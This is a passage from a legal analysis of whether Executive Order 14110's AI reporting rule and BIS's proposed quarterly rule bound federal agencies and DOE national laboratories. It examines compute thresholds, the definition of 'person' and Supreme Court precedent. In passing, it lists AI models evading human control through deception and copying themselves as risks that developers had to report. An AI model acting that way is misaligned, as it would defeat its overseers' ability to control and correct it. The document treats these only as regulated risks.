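# Government developers and the AI reporting rule of Executive Order 14110

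## The 2023 order, the proposed rule and the national laboratories

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the Order"), his main directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters, so that the government would know who was building the largest AI systems. The federal government itself owns some of the world's fastest computers, at the national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE), where researchers use them for many purposes, including training AI models. This raises the question of whether the reporting rule also applied to the government's own developers.

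Hardly anyone seems to have publicly debated whether the reporting requirements applied to government developers while the Order was in force, so the arguments on either side have to come mostly from the legal texts. The answer depends partly on whom those texts cover and partly on whether the government's machines and models were large enough to trigger reporting.

### What the thresholds count

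Size here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs. Each addition or multiplication is one operation, performed either on whole numbers (an integer operation) or on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation (a floating-point operation, or FLOP). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the reporting program, proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have counted that combined step as two operations.

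In the proposal, BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so tuning a finished model on human feedback counts as well as the original training. A cluster is a set of machines connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one run.

The main threshold for a model was a total of 10^26 operations, and the threshold for a cluster was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to bring a model to the model threshold. Real runs never reach that speed. At 40 percent utilization, meaning 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, the same job takes about 29 days.

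The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a peak of 2 exaflops, or 2 × 10^18 operations per second, according to INCITE (2025), the DOE program that awards time on it. This peak, a fiftieth of the cluster threshold, is for calculations on 64-bit numbers, which physical simulations need. The same chips do many more operations per second on the shorter numbers common in AI training. Neither the Order nor the proposed rule specifies a numeric precision (the number of bits per number), and the choice can greatly change how close a government supercomputer comes to the threshold.

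### The national laboratories and their computers

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, according to its *Office of Laboratory Policy*. They do research that is too large or spans too many disciplines for a university or a company to take on. Sixteen of them are federally funded research and development centers, which depend on federal money but are run by contractors.

The arrangement dates from the Second World War. Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service study *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, describes how the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to help develop the atomic bomb. Officials at the time thought the federal service was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists, and many have thought so since. Contractors are exempt from many of the federal restrictions on pay and hiring.

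Contractors vary by laboratory. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley directly, UT-Battelle, LLC runs Oak Ridge, and UChicago Argonne, LLC runs Argonne. In 2018 DOE awarded the contract for Los Alamos to Triad National Security, LLC, a partnership of Battelle Memorial Institute, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the exception among the 17. The laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2020), lists it as both government-owned and government-operated.

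Government developers, meaning federal agencies and national laboratories that train AI models or hold the computers to do so, fall into two legally different groups. Federal employees run the computers at an agency or at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, while at Oak Ridge or Los Alamos a private company, the operating contractor, runs them for DOE. A reporting duty that applied to one group would not necessarily have applied to the other.

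The laboratories had supercomputers long before the government considered regulating AI. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, and simulation has since become a key part of keeping the weapons safe and effective, as the Department of Energy explained in *Why the Nuclear Stockpile Needs Supercomputers* (2011). Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share that work. Sandia's simulation program aims to extend the lifetime of the weapons without test explosions, according to its *About Us* page. This requires software that can model the many physical processes inside a detonation.

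Argonne and Oak Ridge serve a wider range of users. DOE awards 60 percent of the available time on their largest machines through INCITE, which is open to applications from any researcher or research organization in the world. For 2026 it received 143 proposals and accepted 75. One award gives a University of Michigan researcher a million node-hours on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer to build foundation models for materials. A node-hour is one hour on one of the cluster's computers, and foundation models are broadly trained models that others can adapt to particular tasks. In such a project the laboratory possesses the cluster and someone else develops the model. The Order has separate reporting duties for possessing a cluster and for developing a model.

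### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require certain reports from developers within 90 days. Developers owed no reports until the Secretary imposed that requirement. Critics and supporters often wrote as though the Order itself bound developers, but this overlooks the Secretary's role, which matters for how the rule applies to government developers.

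Section 4.2(a)(i) placed the reporting duty for models on "companies" that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to develop them. They had to keep the government informed of their current and planned training activities and of how they protected the training process against physical and digital attack. They also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how they were protected. Possession mattered as well as ownership because a stolen set of weights is a working copy of the model.

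Finally, companies had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and anything the companies had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on four risks: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

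Section 4.2(a)(ii) covered hardware and required much less. It applied to a wider group, "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". Any of these that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not security measures or test results. Neither duty explicitly included or exempted federal agencies or national laboratories. A laboratory might plausibly be an "entity" with a cluster without being a "company" with a model, so whether laboratories had to report must be considered separately for each duty.

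Section 3(k) of the Federal Register text defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from the data itself, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The examples are making it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if safeguards block users from its dangerous abilities.

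Much of what scientists train at a national laboratory would fall outside that description. A weather model, for example, may be very large and still be useful for little besides weather. However, the Order also contains interim thresholds, which apply to "any model" above a given number of operations. This could mean that the number replaced the definition until Commerce wrote something better, or that a model had to meet both the definition and the threshold, since the duty itself still concerns dual-use foundation models. Nobody had to settle the question before the Order ended.

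### The thresholds in the two texts

Section 4.2(b) set the interim thresholds and required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, therefore had a formal say in how large a machine had to be before it was reportable. BIS proposed its thresholds on 11 September 2024, in a new section 702.7 to be added to its existing regulations ("the proposed rule").

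| | The Order, section 4.2(b) | The proposed rule, section 702.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed (theoretical maximum, for AI training) | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
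| Network between the machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of the machines | A single datacenter | No condition |

Tripling the network speed in the cluster threshold would have excluded some clusters with older or cheaper connections. Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have included others, because a developer could no longer stay below the threshold by splitting its chips between two buildings joined by a fast link. In both versions the machines need only be "transitively connected", so a chain of links from one machine to another is enough.

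The phrase "without sparsity" can determine whether a cluster meets the threshold. Many AI chips can skip zeros in a calculation, and manufacturers may advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip half the work. A cluster advertised on that basis at a maximum of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second has a maximum of 0.75 × 10^20 without sparsity, which is below the threshold. The Order does not address sparsity, so under the interim wording the owner could have argued for either figure.

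The Order and the proposed rule also use different verbs. The Order covers those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, while the operative text of the Federal Register proposal covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. Read literally, the proposal leaves out an owner who already had a cluster when the rule took effect and added nothing to it. BIS may not have intended this, since its introduction to the rule still refers to those who possess clusters. But the wording could have decided whether a laboratory with a supercomputer installed years earlier had to report.

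The proposed rule is similarly unclear about which models its threshold covers. A developer would have had to give notice of "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, and the definition of a dual-use foundation model would have mattered only for the questions that BIS sent afterwards. A weather model trained with that much computation would therefore apparently have required notice. Yet in its request for comments BIS described the same threshold as one for dual-use foundation models. The problem was theoretical in September 2024, because by BIS's account all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold.

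The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. A cluster at the Order's cluster threshold, running at full theoretical speed, could pass it in under 17 minutes. BIS did not abandon the biological threshold, but it left biological models out of the quarterly reporting system. The separate survey that was to cover them has no published text.

### The power behind the reports

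The legal authority for all this came from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defense. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President to obtain information from "any person", require reports, inspect books and property, and take sworn testimony, as far as is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress clarified that this power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards.

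Before anyone uses the power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. A court can order someone who defies a subpoena to comply, and can punish them for contempt if they disobey the order. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computers, but the possibility of prison is more serious for whoever willfully refuses.

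Section 705 also bars officials from disclosing answers that the President deems confidential, or that the person supplying them asks to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a person who willfully refuses to answer.

The President had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department in an earlier executive order, and the department passed them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS exercises them under its general rules for industrial surveys, 15 CFR Part 702 ("the survey regulations"), which it issued in 2015 and reproduces for survey recipients. The regulations go further than the statute on secrecy by treating every survey response as confidential, whether or not the respondent asks. Respondents may not leave a question blank because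 of a private nondisclosure agreement. "Every person who receives a survey" must answer it, and the regulations define "person" to include the United States government.

Using this statute for AI was controversial from the start. At a U.S. House hearing in March 2024, one member complained that Congress had never authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the Order invoked emergency powers to extract sensitive proprietary data. This objection, made on behalf of private developers, has little bearing on a federal laboratory, which does not have trade secrets to keep from the federal government as a company does, though its contractor might have some.

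In the Federal Register notice, BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that foundation models could make their products much more capable. It concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to build them, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. BIS also said the government needed warning of dangerous capabilities that an adversary might exploit. This reasoning is almost entirely about private industry. Some of the concerns, such as theft of the weights, would also apply to a government laboratory with a frontier-scale model, but BIS did not discuss such a laboratory.

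### The survey of January 2024 and the proposed procedure

As far as the public record shows, BIS used its power over AI developers once. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford University event, and *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), from the law firm Akin Gump, alerted the firm's clients the same day. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) presented the reporting duty as accomplished, stating that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share vital information, including safety test results, and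 report large computing clusters.

The survey's legal effect was narrower than the announcement suggests, because it bound only the organizations that received it. BIS described the recipients as companies with plans to build models and did not name them, so an organization that merely owned a large cluster would not obviously have been included. Because the responses are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether any government developer took part. BIS later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release that accompanied the proposed rule.

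The proposed rule would have replaced this with a standing duty to report. Instead of waiting for a letter, developers and cluster owners would have had to work out for themselves whether they were "covered U.S. persons", a term that includes entities organized under U.S. law, and then report. Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have covered the quarter just ended and anything planned for the following six months, so an April notice would have included plans through mid-October.

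After receiving a notice, BIS would have sent the developer questions on the subjects in section 4.2(a)(i) and anything else it wanted to know about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to revise any answers BIS returned as incomplete, and seven days to clarify any that were unclear.

A developer would also have had to send BIS a statement each quarter for seven quarters after its last reportable activity, affirming that it had nothing to report. If the rule had been in force in 2025, a laboratory that carried out a single reportable run that August would have announced the plan in April and July, reported the run in October, and then sent its seven statements, the last in July 2027.

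BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies then exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and put the total burden on all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Nothing in the estimate suggests that BIS had national laboratories in mind. But BIS made the estimate to show that the rule would not burden small businesses, so it is weak evidence of whom the rule would legally cover.

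BIS took comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. In the 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, Part 702 still ends at section 702.6. The quarterly notices, the 300 Gbit/s network condition and the words "without sparsity" therefore never became law. Section 705, the survey regulations and, for the companies that received it, the January 2024 survey did have legal force. The Order backed that survey as the President's instruction to Commerce until President Donald Trump revoked the Order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

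## The case that federal agencies were covered

The best argument that federal agencies had to report comes from the Commerce Department's regulations. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to "any person", so an agency could be required to report only if it counted as a person.

Congress defined "person" broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the DPA, the term includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, any other organized group of persons, and "any State or local government or agency thereof". A state agency that built a huge AI cluster would therefore be a person under the Act, but the list does not mention the federal government.

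In 2015, BIS extended the definition of "person" in its survey regulations to include governments. Section 702.6 repeats the statutory list and then adds the governments of the United States, the District of Columbia and the US territories, "or any department, agency or commission thereof". Under this definition, BIS can survey the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which DOE runs with its own employees. The definition applies throughout Part 702, where BIS proposed in 2024 to put its quarterly AI reporting rule.

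### BIS's reasons for adding the federal government

When BIS published the regulations in the Federal Register (2015), it explained the addition partly on grammatical grounds. The Act lists what "person" includes, and a list that follows "includes" need not be complete. BIS concluded that Congress had left the list open on purpose, because the agency carrying out the Act would need discretion to decide who was likely to have relevant information about each industry.

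BIS also argued that its surveys had to include federal bodies to achieve the statute's purpose. Its earlier studies had shown that the federal government contributes significantly to the industrial base through research, technology development, testing, manufacturing, and repair and overhaul, so a survey that left out federal bodies could miss important information. This reasoning fits the national laboratories well, because a laboratory that buys one of the world's fastest computers has detailed knowledge of the chips, the networks and the companies that supply them.

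Finally, BIS wrote that it had "historically interpreted the statute to apply to units of the U.S. Government" and did not regard the new wording as a substantive change. It said this while certifying that the rule would not burden small businesses, and gave no examples.

Other parts of the regulations also suggest that federal agencies were covered. BIS chooses recipients by how likely they are to have relevant information, whether they make, buy, use or research a technology. In 2015 it stated that the nature of the recipient is not decisive, and it named government agencies among those it might survey. It may excuse a recipient that has no presence in the United States, has no connection with the technology, has been in business for less than a year, or would find answering impractical or too time-consuming. The regulations do not exempt federal bodies as such.

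Nobody seems to have challenged the definition of "person" when BIS proposed it, so BIS did not have to defend it. BIS received two public comments on the whole rule. One commenter thought the DPA might be outdated, and the other wrote about corporate citizenship and insurance law.

### A survey that federal depots answered

BIS's claim about its past practice has some support. In June 2007 the Naval Air Systems Command, suspecting that counterfeit electronic parts were getting into weapons, asked BIS to study the problem. BIS's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) describes how the bureau used section 705 to survey the whole supply chain, including the military organizations at the end of it.

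BIS first visited military depots, contractors, distributors and a manufacturer to learn how parts changed hands. It then wrote five related questionnaires of about 80 questions each, one for each part of the supply chain, covering the years 2005 to 2008. The questions dealt with how each organization bought, tested and stored parts, and what it did when it found a fake. BIS tested the drafts on organizations of each kind, got approval from the Office of Management and Budget, and sent the questionnaires out.

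The survey received 387 responses, of which 53 came from organizations within the Department of Defense. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes most of the military's electronic parts, accounted for 19 of the 53. The other 34 came from organizations such as arsenals, maintenance depots and naval supply centers. Fourteen of the 53 had encountered counterfeit parts. Across the whole supply chain, respondents reported 3,868 incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008.

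The study shows that BIS was sending section 705 questionnaires to federal bodies several years before it added those bodies to its definition. BIS would have wanted their answers because a study of fake parts in weapons would have been much less useful without information from the people who maintain the weapons.

The *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is weaker evidence that the federal organizations it surveyed had a legal duty to answer. BIS described its section 705 surveys as mandatory, and a version of the questionnaire carried a notice that a response was required. But the Navy had asked for the study, so the military had its own reasons to cooperate. Nothing in the account suggests that any federal organization refused, or that BIS threatened one with a subpoena. The respondents were also depots and supply centers, not research laboratories,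 and the survey asked about parts they had bought, not technology they had developed.

### How the Order's wording helps

BIS never publicly applied its 2015 reasoning to government AI clusters, so extending that reasoning from the survey regulations to the Order is an inference. The inference is easier to make for clusters than for models, because the Order uses different terms for who must report on each.

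The duty to report clusters in section 4.2(a)(ii) extended beyond companies to "other organizations or entities". A federal department is an organization, and DOE acquires and possesses supercomputers in the ordinary sense of those words. Covering government machines also made practical sense if the purpose was to learn how much large-scale AI computing the country had, because a list without the government's own clusters could have been badly incomplete.

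The duty to report models applied only to "companies", and a federal agency is not a company in any usual sense. BIS's wide definition of "person" does not change this, because it covers whom BIS may survey under the DPA, while the Order sets out whom the President told Commerce to survey. An agency had to fit both BIS's definition and the Order's terms before the Order could have led to a report from it. DOE arguably fits both when the report concerns a cluster, but it fits only BIS's definition when the report concerns a model.

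The difference between the two paragraphs strengthens the cluster argument somewhat. The drafters used "companies" in one and much wider words in the next, which must cover someone who is not a company. However, universities and nonprofit institutes with large clusters would be enough to explain the wider words, so the contrast does not prove that the drafters had federal agencies in mind.

### Whether BIS could add the federal government to the list

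An agency cannot widen a statute by regulation, and BIS said in 2015 that its rule would not require anyone to supply information that the statute did not already require. The definition in section 702.6 is therefore valid only if the word "person" in the statute already covered the federal government.

For the first four decades of the Defense Production Act, its definition of "person" clearly covered federal agencies. In the original text, the U.S. Congress (1950) provided that "person" "includes the United States or any agency thereof", along with any other government, but it exempted the United States and those other governments from the Act's punishments. Congress thus expected federal agencies to have obligations under the Act, but not to face prosecution for breaking them. By BIS's account, the Commerce Department has conducted surveys under the Act since the mid-1980s, so the practice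 began while this wording was in force.

Congress then removed the wording when it replaced the Act's whole list of definitions in section 132 of *Public Law 102-558* (1992). The new definition of "person" kept state and local governments but left out the United States. BIS's 2015 explanation mentions neither the original wording nor the change. This is a serious omission because the change is the best evidence against BIS's reading.

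A defender of BIS could reply that the omission was accidental. Congress was expanding six definitions into 17, and the new text gives no reason for dropping the federal government. But the details make an accident less likely. The 1950 definition covered the United States and "any other government", and the new one covers "any State or local government". Someone seems to have gone through the governments and decided which to keep. The exemption from punishment disappeared at the same time. If federal agencies were still persons after 1992, Congress had silently removed their protection from criminal penalties, which seems improbable. (States and cities did lose that protection, so this point is not conclusive.)

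The history also weakens BIS's argument from grammar, because the 1950 definition used "includes" too, and Congress still thought it necessary to name the United States.

#### The presumption about the sovereign

Courts presume that when Congress writes "person" in a statute, the word does not mean the sovereign, that is, the government itself. This presumption is old, and two modern decisions show how courts apply it. It makes BIS's position even harder to defend.

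In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a private individual sued a state agency under the False Claims Act. The act makes "any person" liable for submitting false claims for payment to the federal government, and it allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state was not a "person" who could be liable in such a suit. It explained that courts may disregard the presumption that "person" excludes the sovereign only on "some affirmative showing of statutory intent to the contrary".

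In *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service et al* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption to a federal agency. A company had accused the Postal Service of infringing its patent on a way of processing undeliverable mail. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent claims through a procedure open to "a person" other than the patent's owner. The justices decided, six to three, that the Postal Service was not a person and could not use the procedure. They rejected its argument that the presumption should be weaker when an agency wants a benefit. They also repeated that the presumption is especially strong when someone claims that Congress has exposed a government to a new liability. A mandatory survey is a burden, so it is closer to the cases where the presumption is strong.

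BIS would have one good answer to the presumption, which the Court applies when a statute does not define "person". The DPA does define it. The definition also names state governments, which are sovereigns too, so Congress plainly did not use the word only for private parties.

But the definition still omits the federal government, and the Court has drawn conclusions from a very similar omission. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for words in federal statutes, provides that "person" includes corporations, partnerships, individuals and several other private bodies. In *Return Mail*, the majority took the federal government's absence from that list as a sign that Congress had not meant to include it. If "includes" did not extend that list to the government, it is hard to see why it should extend the DPA's, since Congress once named the government there and then removed it.

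*Return Mail* also weakens BIS's argument from purpose. The dissenting justices thought that letting agencies use the procedure would serve the patent law's aim of providing a cheaper alternative to litigation. The majority replied that furthering a statute's broad purpose does not overcome the presumption without some other sign that Congress meant to include the government. The purpose BIS relies on, better surveys, is broad in the same way.

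The DPA defines the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources of materials and services for national defense, and a domestic source as a "business concern", so a federal laboratory is not part of the base. BIS can answer that it surveys those who know about an industry as well as those who belong to it, and the power in section 705 is not limited to businesses. Still, the definition makes it harder to argue that studies of the industrial base necessarily include the government.

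#### What is left of BIS's argument

BIS's past practice is probably its strongest remaining point. Earlier Supreme Court decisions allow judges deciding whether "person" includes the government to consider a statute's purpose, subject matter, context, legislative history and interpretation by the executive branch. In *Return Mail*, the majority accepted that it might consider the Patent Office's long-standing view that agencies could use an older procedure, but gave that view no weight because the case concerned a newer and very different procedure. BIS's interpretation, by contrast, concerns the same power it was using, and the counterfeit study shows that BIS acted on that interpretation after 1992.

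Congress has also amended the DPA's definitions several times since then without changing the wording of "person", which could suggest that it was content with BIS's practice. But only one of those amendments, in December 2023, came after BIS had published its definition. It dealt with businesses in Australia and the United Kingdom, so it is weak evidence that Congress approved of surveys of federal agencies.

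The Vermont case supports BIS on one point. A separate section of the False Claims Act lets the Attorney General demand information from "any person", and Congress defined the word to include states for that section. The U.S. Supreme Court found this entirely appropriate, since states often have useful evidence about private contractors. BIS's case for surveying agencies is much the same: they have useful information about an industry, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. But the DPA has had no wording that expressly includes federal agencies since 1992.

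A court would therefore have had good reasons to reject BIS's definition. Until a court did so or BIS changed it, the definition was part of the regulations BIS worked under, and it was in force for as long as the Order was. BIS could have sent DOE a survey and cited a published rule that required an answer.

### The power to ask and the duty to answer

Being a "person" did not by itself oblige an agency to do anything. The survey regulations bind only those who receive a survey, so a federal agency with a cluster above the threshold had no obligation under them unless BIS sent it a survey.

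The only known survey, in January 2024, went to companies, and the public record does not show that any federal agency received it. Even if BIS's definition was valid and section 4.2(a)(ii) covered government clusters, there is no evidence that a federal agency ever had a duty to report one.

BIS's power was in one respect wider than the Order, because Commerce already held the section 705 power and did not need section 4.2's permission to ask questions. The word "companies" limited only what the President had told Commerce to collect about models. If BIS's definition was valid, it could therefore have surveyed an agency about a large model as well as a cluster, provided that the questions served a proper study of the industrial base. But an agency would not have broken any rule by failing to report a model that BIS had never asked about.

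The definition would have mattered much more under the proposed rule, because an agency with a large enough computing system would have had to decide for itself whether it was covered, without waiting for a letter. The general definition of "person" in the same part of BIS's regulations includes every federal department, which would have been a reason to think it was. But the proposal placed the duty on "covered U.S. persons", a term with its own definition, and the agency's lawyers would have had to decide which definition governed.

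## The case that federal agencies were not covered

The argument against coverage is strongest for AI models, because the Order requires "companies" to report them and uses a different word, "agency," for government bodies. Section 3(a) defines "agency" by reference to an existing federal statute and excludes the independent regulatory agencies.

The drafters used the term "agency" with some care. Section 4.3 told the head of each agency with regulatory authority over critical infrastructure to assess the risks of using AI there and to send the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 90 days and at least once a year afterwards. The same paragraph only "encouraged" independent regulators to contribute, because section 3(a) had excluded them from the definition of "agency". Drafters who drew that distinction would probably not have called DOE a company.

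The President also tended to address a department's head directly when he wanted a report from the department. Section 4.3 required the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software, and to report the results to the President's national security adviser within 270 days. Section 4.1(b), which concerns DOE's own AI work, required the Secretary of Energy to develop tools and testbeds for checking whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. That paragraph would have been a natural place to require reports on DOE's own models and computers, but it doesn't.

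The argument is weaker for clusters, because the duty to report them extended to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". DOE's lawyers could still have relied on a common rule of interpretation, under which general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the specific ones before them. Companies and individuals are private, so the "other organizations or entities" would be private too.

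Two other passages in the Order count against this. Section 3(f), which defines commercially available information, refers to "governmental or non-governmental entities", so the drafters did call government bodies entities. Section 2 told agencies to consider the views of a list of groups that begins with "other agencies" and ends with "other relevant organizations", which suggests that an agency is a kind of organization. The lawyers could reply that both passages mention government expressly and the cluster paragraph does not. The Order's wording does not settle whether the cluster paragraph covered federal agencies.

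### What BIS left out of "company"

When BIS defined "company" for AI reporting in the proposed rule, it evidently started from its existing definition of "person", which has named the federal government since 2015. The current definition of "person" is in the eCFR's *§ 702.6 Definitions*, and the proposed definition of "company" is in the Federal Register notice.

| | "Person" in section 702.6 | "Company" in proposed section 702.7 |
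|---|---|---|
| Opening verb | "includes" | "means" |
| Individuals | Listed | Left out |
| Corporations, partnerships, associations and other organized groups | Listed | Listed |
| State and local governments | Listed | Left out |
| The governments of the United States, the District of Columbia and the territories | Listed | Left out |
| Examples of organized groups | Labor unions, academic institutions, charitable organizations | Academic institutions, research centers |
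| Nonprofit corporations and those without public shareholders | Covered | Covered |

BIS repeated the paragraph on corporations and organized groups almost word for word, along with most of its explanatory note, but dropped both paragraphs on governments. The two texts are so close that whoever wrote the new one must have had the old one at hand. They are very unlikely to have overlooked the federal government.

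The change from "includes" to "means" also suggests that federal agencies were not covered. In 2015, BIS justified adding the federal government by arguing that "includes" introduces an open list. "Means" normally introduces a complete list, so BIS could not have used the same argument to add federal agencies to "company".

Section 702.6 also contains the phrase "any other organized group of persons", but it has a separate paragraph for the federal government, which would be unnecessary if departments were already organized groups. A supporter of coverage could still point to BIS's explanation that the phrase may cover any group of people "organized in some manner", which certainly describes a federal department. The new example of "research centers" might also describe the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

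BIS left out individuals as well as governments, probably because nobody would call either a company. The Order itself distinguishes companies from the others who had to report clusters, so BIS may have been defining only the word "company," without deciding whether a government with a cluster had to report. The omission is good evidence that agencies did not have to report models as companies, but much weaker evidence that they did not have to report clusters.

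### Whether an agency is a "covered U.S. person"

The proposed rule placed the reporting duty on every "covered U.S. person", not only on companies. The term covers U.S. citizens, lawful permanent residents, and any "person (individual) located in the United States". It also covers any "entity—including organizations, companies, and corporations" that is "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it, along with the entity's foreign branches.

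BIS used the term "covered U.S. person" for both models and clusters. If an agency was a covered U.S. person, it would have had to report a large training run as well as a large cluster, although the Order required model reports only from companies. BIS probably did not intend to go further than the Order, since its introduction to the rule described covered U.S. persons as those subject to the reporting requirements of section 4.2(a) of the Order.

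The definition more naturally describes businesses than federal departments. Lawyers generally use "organized under the laws of" for bodies that people form under a general statute, as founders do when they incorporate a company in Delaware, whereas Congress creates a department directly. "Foreign branches" is also used more often of businesses than of government departments. Read literally, however, the definition could include a department, because a department is an organization that exists because of a federal law. In DOE's case, that law is called the Department of Energy Organization Act.

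Other Commerce Department regulations show that the department's drafters knew how to address the federal government expressly. The definition of "person" for surveys of international trade in services names the United States Government and its agencies (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The definition of "entity" in a rule on the security of technology supply chains ends with any "other non-U.S. governmental organization", which apparently leaves out American agencies (eCFR).

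These examples support both sides. If Commerce names the federal government when it wants to include it, the omission in the AI rule suggests that agencies were not covered. But if Commerce needed special wording to keep agencies out of "entity", the word alone might include them. A court would probably have preferred the narrower reading because of the presumption about the sovereign, although that presumption applies to undefined terms and BIS had defined this one.

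*BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, similarly noted that the rule did not mention subsidiaries of American entities and took this to suggest that they were not covered. By the same logic, agencies would not be covered either. But a subsidiary incorporated in the United States is itself an entity organized under American law, so it would have had to report whether or not the rule mentioned subsidiaries. The lack of a specific mention matters only if the rule's general words are unclear, as they are for agencies.

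#### Whether the general definition of "person" still applied

BIS proposed to add the AI rule to its general survey regulations, where "person" includes every federal department. A supporter of coverage could therefore argue that the word has the same meaning in "covered U.S. person."

However, BIS defined the whole phrase separately for AI reporting, and a specific definition normally takes precedence over a general one. BIS also limited part of the new definition to human beings by adding "(individual)" to the word "person". Without that addition, the rule would have covered "any person located in the United States", and the general meaning of "person" would have brought in nearly every federal agency. BIS may have added the word to avoid covering foreign companies with American offices, but it would have kept agencies out as well. Steptoe summarized this part as covering "entities located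 within the United States", which would include agencies, but the rule's text does not support that summary.

### Whom BIS expected to report

Everything BIS published about its plans suggests it had private industry in mind. The January 2024 survey went to companies. In the Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that the quarterly reporting duty would apply to the companies that had completed the survey and "any other companies" with dual-use foundation models or large clusters.

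The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that zero to 15 "well-resourced technology companies" would exceed the thresholds, which fits the reading that federal agencies were not covered. BIS classified the respondents under the industry code for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, and summarized the proposal as requirements for "large technology companies". Its press release also described the rule as one for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers".

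When BIS added government bodies to its definition of "person" in 2015, it had to certify that its survey regulations would not burden small organizations, and it explained that those bodies were not small. It made the same kind of certification for the AI rule and even defined "small governmental jurisdiction", but it never discussed governments that might have to report. If BIS had expected federal departments to file quarterly notices, it would probably have mentioned them.

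The estimate of zero to 15 does not show whether BIS thought agencies were exempt. BIS could have counted only companies for that reason, or because it thought no agency had a large enough model or cluster.

Business vocabulary is also a poor guide to whom the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can survey. The general survey regulations, as BIS reproduces them, describe a typical questionnaire as asking about sales and financial statements, and a "facility" as a place that produces revenue and is often a profit-and-loss center. Yet military depots answered a BIS survey in the counterfeit-parts study. BIS's language shows that it did not have agencies in mind when it wrote the AI rule, but not that it considered them and decided to leave them out.

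### Enforcement between two agencies

The proposed rule had no penalties of its own, so BIS would have relied on the subpoenas, court orders, fines and prison terms that the Defense Production Act already provides.

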